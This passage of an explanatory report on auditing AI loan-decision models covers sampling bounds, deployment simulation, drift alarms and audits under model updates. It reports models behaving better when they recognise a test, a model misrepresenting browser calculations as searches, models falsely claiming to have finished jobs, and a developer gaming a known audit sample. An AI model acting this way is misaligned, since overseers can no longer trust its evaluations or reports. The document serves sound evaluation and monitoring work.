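The bound does not hold if developers fix the defects an inspection finds and then retest the model on the same sample. Suppose the model has a wrong-reason rate of 1%, and the inspector finds three defects in a sample of 299 applications. The engineers train the model on those three until tone no longer affects its decisions on them, and the inspector repeats the test on the same 299. The model passes, but if the training changed nothing else, 997 of the original 1,000 defects remain in the lot. This procedure always passes such a model, although a zero-failure plan should pass it at most 5% of the time.

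The same problem arises if the developer sees the sample before the first test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines audits that use cryptography to prove that a particular model passed. In its example, a health insurer that knows the audit data builds a model that does well on those cases but wrongly denies many other claims. The proof is valid, but it shows only that the model passed on data the insurer had already seen.

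The remedy is to finalise the model before drawing the sample. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes generating the test inputs from a public random value, such as a lottery draw, that nobody knows until the owner has committed to a model and the auditor to the criteria. The lender could number the applications in its log and use the draw to choose which ones to inspect. Engineers can study the first sample as closely as they like to diagnose problems, but the repaired model needs a new sample. The developer still has to disclose any failed attempts.

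### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects a test. Suppose the lender's model detects a share *r* of the inspections, regardless of the application, and decides all of those on proper grounds. The inspector then observes (1 − *r*) times the true rate, which has the same effect as a sensitivity of 1 − *r*. If the model detects 90% of inspections, a 0.1% limit requires about 30,000 clean results instead of 2,995.

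Current models can readily recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. It said yes for 99% to 100% of records from conventional tests and 5.4% of those from real use, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about its overseers in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily act on that knowledge, so *r* can't be estimated from these figures. But they suggest that a lender shouldn't certify a model on invented applications that look like an exam.

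Using decisions from the log avoids part of the problem, because the model made them in real use. The inspector still has to rerun each application with altered letters, and a model that detected the rerun could ignore the tone it had relied on earlier. The lender should therefore send reruns through the same system as live applications, with the same instructions and format.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

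Williams and colleagues wanted to estimate, before releasing a new model, how often it would misbehave in use. They take real conversations with an older model, remove its last response and have the new model write a replacement. A grader model checks the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hate speech, invented facts and lying about tools. The share of faulty replacements is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

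They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The table compares the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and the other assumes the previous model's rate won't change.

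| Question | Simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the direction of change, disallowed content that changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 (difficult prompts) |
| Right about the direction of change, all disallowed content | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 (difficult prompts) |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, disallowed content | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 (difficult prompts) |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, all categories | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 (no change) |

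OpenAI's headline figure of 92% is the 12 out of 13, which excludes the smaller changes, where the simulation did worse. Nobody can tell before release which changes will be large. On the overall score that the researchers chose in advance, the simulation did no better than assuming no change. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

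OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

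Chance can't explain an error that large. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 from about 200,000 conversations corresponds to roughly three cases, and the usual 95% upper bound for three cases is about 4 per 100,000. The real rate was nine times that bound. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, and calculate that with a perfect simulation the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less than these differences. They warn that this may not hold when a new model has abilities that change how people use it.

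The method also can't detect very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the floor at about one case in 200,000 messages, but the simulation can miss behaviour that is more common than that. Behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate would be absent from 200,000 independent messages 37% of the time, and finding no cases in a sample of that size only shows, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 67,000. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the paper sets a higher threshold of about one in 35,000. That figure holds only if the auditors notice every kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

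Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts of real rates from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent private data. The researchers could also use the WildChat forecasts to identify the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger for six categories linked to tool use and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little work of that kind.

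None of this measures wrong reasons directly, because the grader judges the text of the response and the model's written reasoning. But the lender could use the same design by running last quarter's applications through a new model and inspecting a random sample of the results with altered letters. If the simulation matches the live system, the lender can use a clean sample to certify the new model on last quarter's applications, then apply the ratio bound to next quarter's mix. Calculator hacking shows how badly this can fail when the simulation is a poor match, so the lender should still inspect real decisions after the release.

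### Fresh samples and continuing inspection

The most reliable remedy for a changed model is to inspect a fresh sample for each release. At a limit of 0.1%, a developer who releases a new version every month needs at least 2,995 inspections a month. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, rather than on a fixed date, and having companies record the exact version behind every response. The lender can also run the same few hundred applications every day as a crude check. A sudden change in the verdicts would reveal an unannounced update, although steady verdicts wouldn't prove that the reasons are unchanged.

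Because the applicants can change, the lender has to keep inspecting decisions. If it spreads 2,995 random inspections over a quarter, the inspector examines about 33 of each day's 1,100 decisions. If the wrong-reason rate suddenly rises to 1%, the inspector finds the first defect after about three days on average, or after about 15 days if the rate is 0.2%. At either rate, the model makes about 33 wrong-reason decisions for each one the inspector finds, because the inspector sees one decision in 33. If inspection catches only 60% of the defects examined, the model makes about 56 for each one found.

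Factories adjust the amount of inspection to the recent record. *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a chart of the international standard's rules, gives these steps:

- Inspection becomes tighter if two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail.
- It returns to normal after five consecutive lots pass.
- It stops altogether if five lots fail under tightened inspection, since the process is evidently not under control.
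- A long enough good record allows reduced inspection, and a single failed lot ends it.

*MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, also requires the producer to correct the cause of the defects before inspection returns to normal. That condition would suit the lender, because five good weeks after a bad one may only mean that fewer troublesome applications came in. The lender would also need weekly lots, since five quarterly lots take more than a year.

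ISO intends these rules for lots from one production process, so a good record under an old version of a model shouldn't qualify the new version for reduced inspection. The latest edition of the standard also lets producers with a good record leave some lots uninspected, which Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, describes as a way to save resources. But a rented model can change without notice, and it might do so during a week that isn't inspected.

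### Drift alarms

A drift alarm is a statistical test that runs continuously and warns when the model's error rate has risen. The alarm in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) goes off when a lower confidence limit for the current rate exceeds an upper confidence limit for the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, so it remains valid when the lender checks it after every inspection.

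If the test tracks the average rate since monitoring began, a long period with a low rate delays the alarm. Suppose the rate of wrong-reason behaviour is 0.05% for the first 10,000 inspections and 0.5% afterwards. The true overall average takes another 1,250 inspections to reach 0.1%, and the test needs longer to confirm it. To avoid this delay, the paper describes starting a new test at every point in time and responding to the first one that detects a change.

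The larger difficulty is that a small rise produces few defects. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of changes in systems that answer only when they are confident and pass other cases on. When the relation between inputs and correct answers shifted by 2.5%, monitoring caught the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. The lender's margins are much smaller. If its defect rate were 0.2%, twice its limit, 2,000 random inspections would contain four defects on average, but even a model exactly at the limit would produce four or more about 14% of the time.

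*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes an alarm that avoids the shortage of checked cases because it needs only production data, not the correct answers. The lender would track a suspicion score on all 100,000 decisions instead of inspecting a few thousand. The alarm reacts quickly to a new problem, but only if the problem affects the score, so it can't replace random inspection.

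### Reweighting the old sample

If only the mix of applications has changed, the lender can reuse old inspections by weighting each subgroup by its new share of traffic. The worst-case rule for stratified samples then gives a bound of 3 times the largest subgroup ratio of new traffic share to number of inspections. In the self-employed example, a proportional sample of 2,995 included about 60 self-employed applicants. If they grow to 40% of traffic, the bound is 3 × 0.4/60, or 2%, the same as the ratio bound.

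The formula also shows where to add inspections. To restore the 0.1% limit, the lender needs about 1,200 clean inspections of self-employed applicants, so another 1,140 are enough. Everyone else now makes up 60% of applicants and requires about 1,800 inspections, and the lender already has 2,935. A fresh sample would require more than twice as many new inspections.

Reweighting the old results works only if the model's rate of wrong-reason behaviour within each subgroup has stayed the same. If the new self-employed applicants are mostly delivery drivers and the old ones were mostly dentists, the old rate for self-employed applicants may not apply. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on recalibrating judge models, proves that exact weights correct the average when only the inputs have changed. It lists four reasons a correction with estimated weights might fail: the same input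 now leads to a different outcome, the old sample lacks some of the new inputs, the weights are wrong, or there is too little data.

Priye and colleagues measured how such corrections affect precision and the share of requests answered. In one experiment, a system with a precision target of 90% received many more requests outside its intended range, and its precision fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the correct answers changed but the inputs did not, reweighting could not help because there was no change in the inputs to correct for. Recalibrating with fresh labels helped with a shift of 5%, but roughly halved the number of answers. With a shift of 10%, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

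### A theory of auditing under updates

Ideally, one audit would cover a model and all its planned updates. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, work out when this is possible for statistical parity, the difference between two groups' approval rates. The owner tells the auditor which models it might switch to. In a weak audit, the auditor uses a sample of the current model's decisions to find one permitted replacement with nearly the same parity. In a strong audit, the auditor must identify every such replacement, so the owner can choose among them.

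The number of decisions needed for a weak audit depends on how many different patterns of treatment the permitted models can produce. Ajarra and Basu measure this with a quantity they call the SP dimension. For example, straight-line classifiers can label three points in a plane in eight ways. If two of the points belong to one group and the third to the other, some of those labellings treat the groups alike, and only five distinct patterns remain. The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 2.3, compared with 3 for the VC dimension, the usual measure of how hard a class of models is to learn. To estimate parity to within ε, a weak audit needs a sample that grows at least in proportion to

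SP dimension / ε²

If the VC dimension is infinite, neither kind of audit is possible, so an owner who reserves the right to switch to anything can't get a certificate that covers the switch.

The number of decisions required grows in proportion to 1/ε², which makes it very large at the lender's scale. For a list of 1,000 permitted models and 95% confidence, the paper's formula, with its constants taken at face value, gives about 2.2 million decisions for an accuracy of one percentage point and 216 million for 0.1 points. The zero-failure plan needs far fewer because it only rules out high rates for one fixed model. In experiments with 1,000 labelled cases, Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple classifier with neural networks and random forests, and estimated parity with errors of 2.3 percentage points on criminal-justice data and 0.8 on school data.

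The theory covers a property that an auditor can calculate from decisions alone. Two loan models can have identical approval rates for every group while one bases its decisions on debts and the other on tone, so a change to the model can preserve parity and still alter the wrong-reason rate. Ajarra and Basu leave language models to future work.
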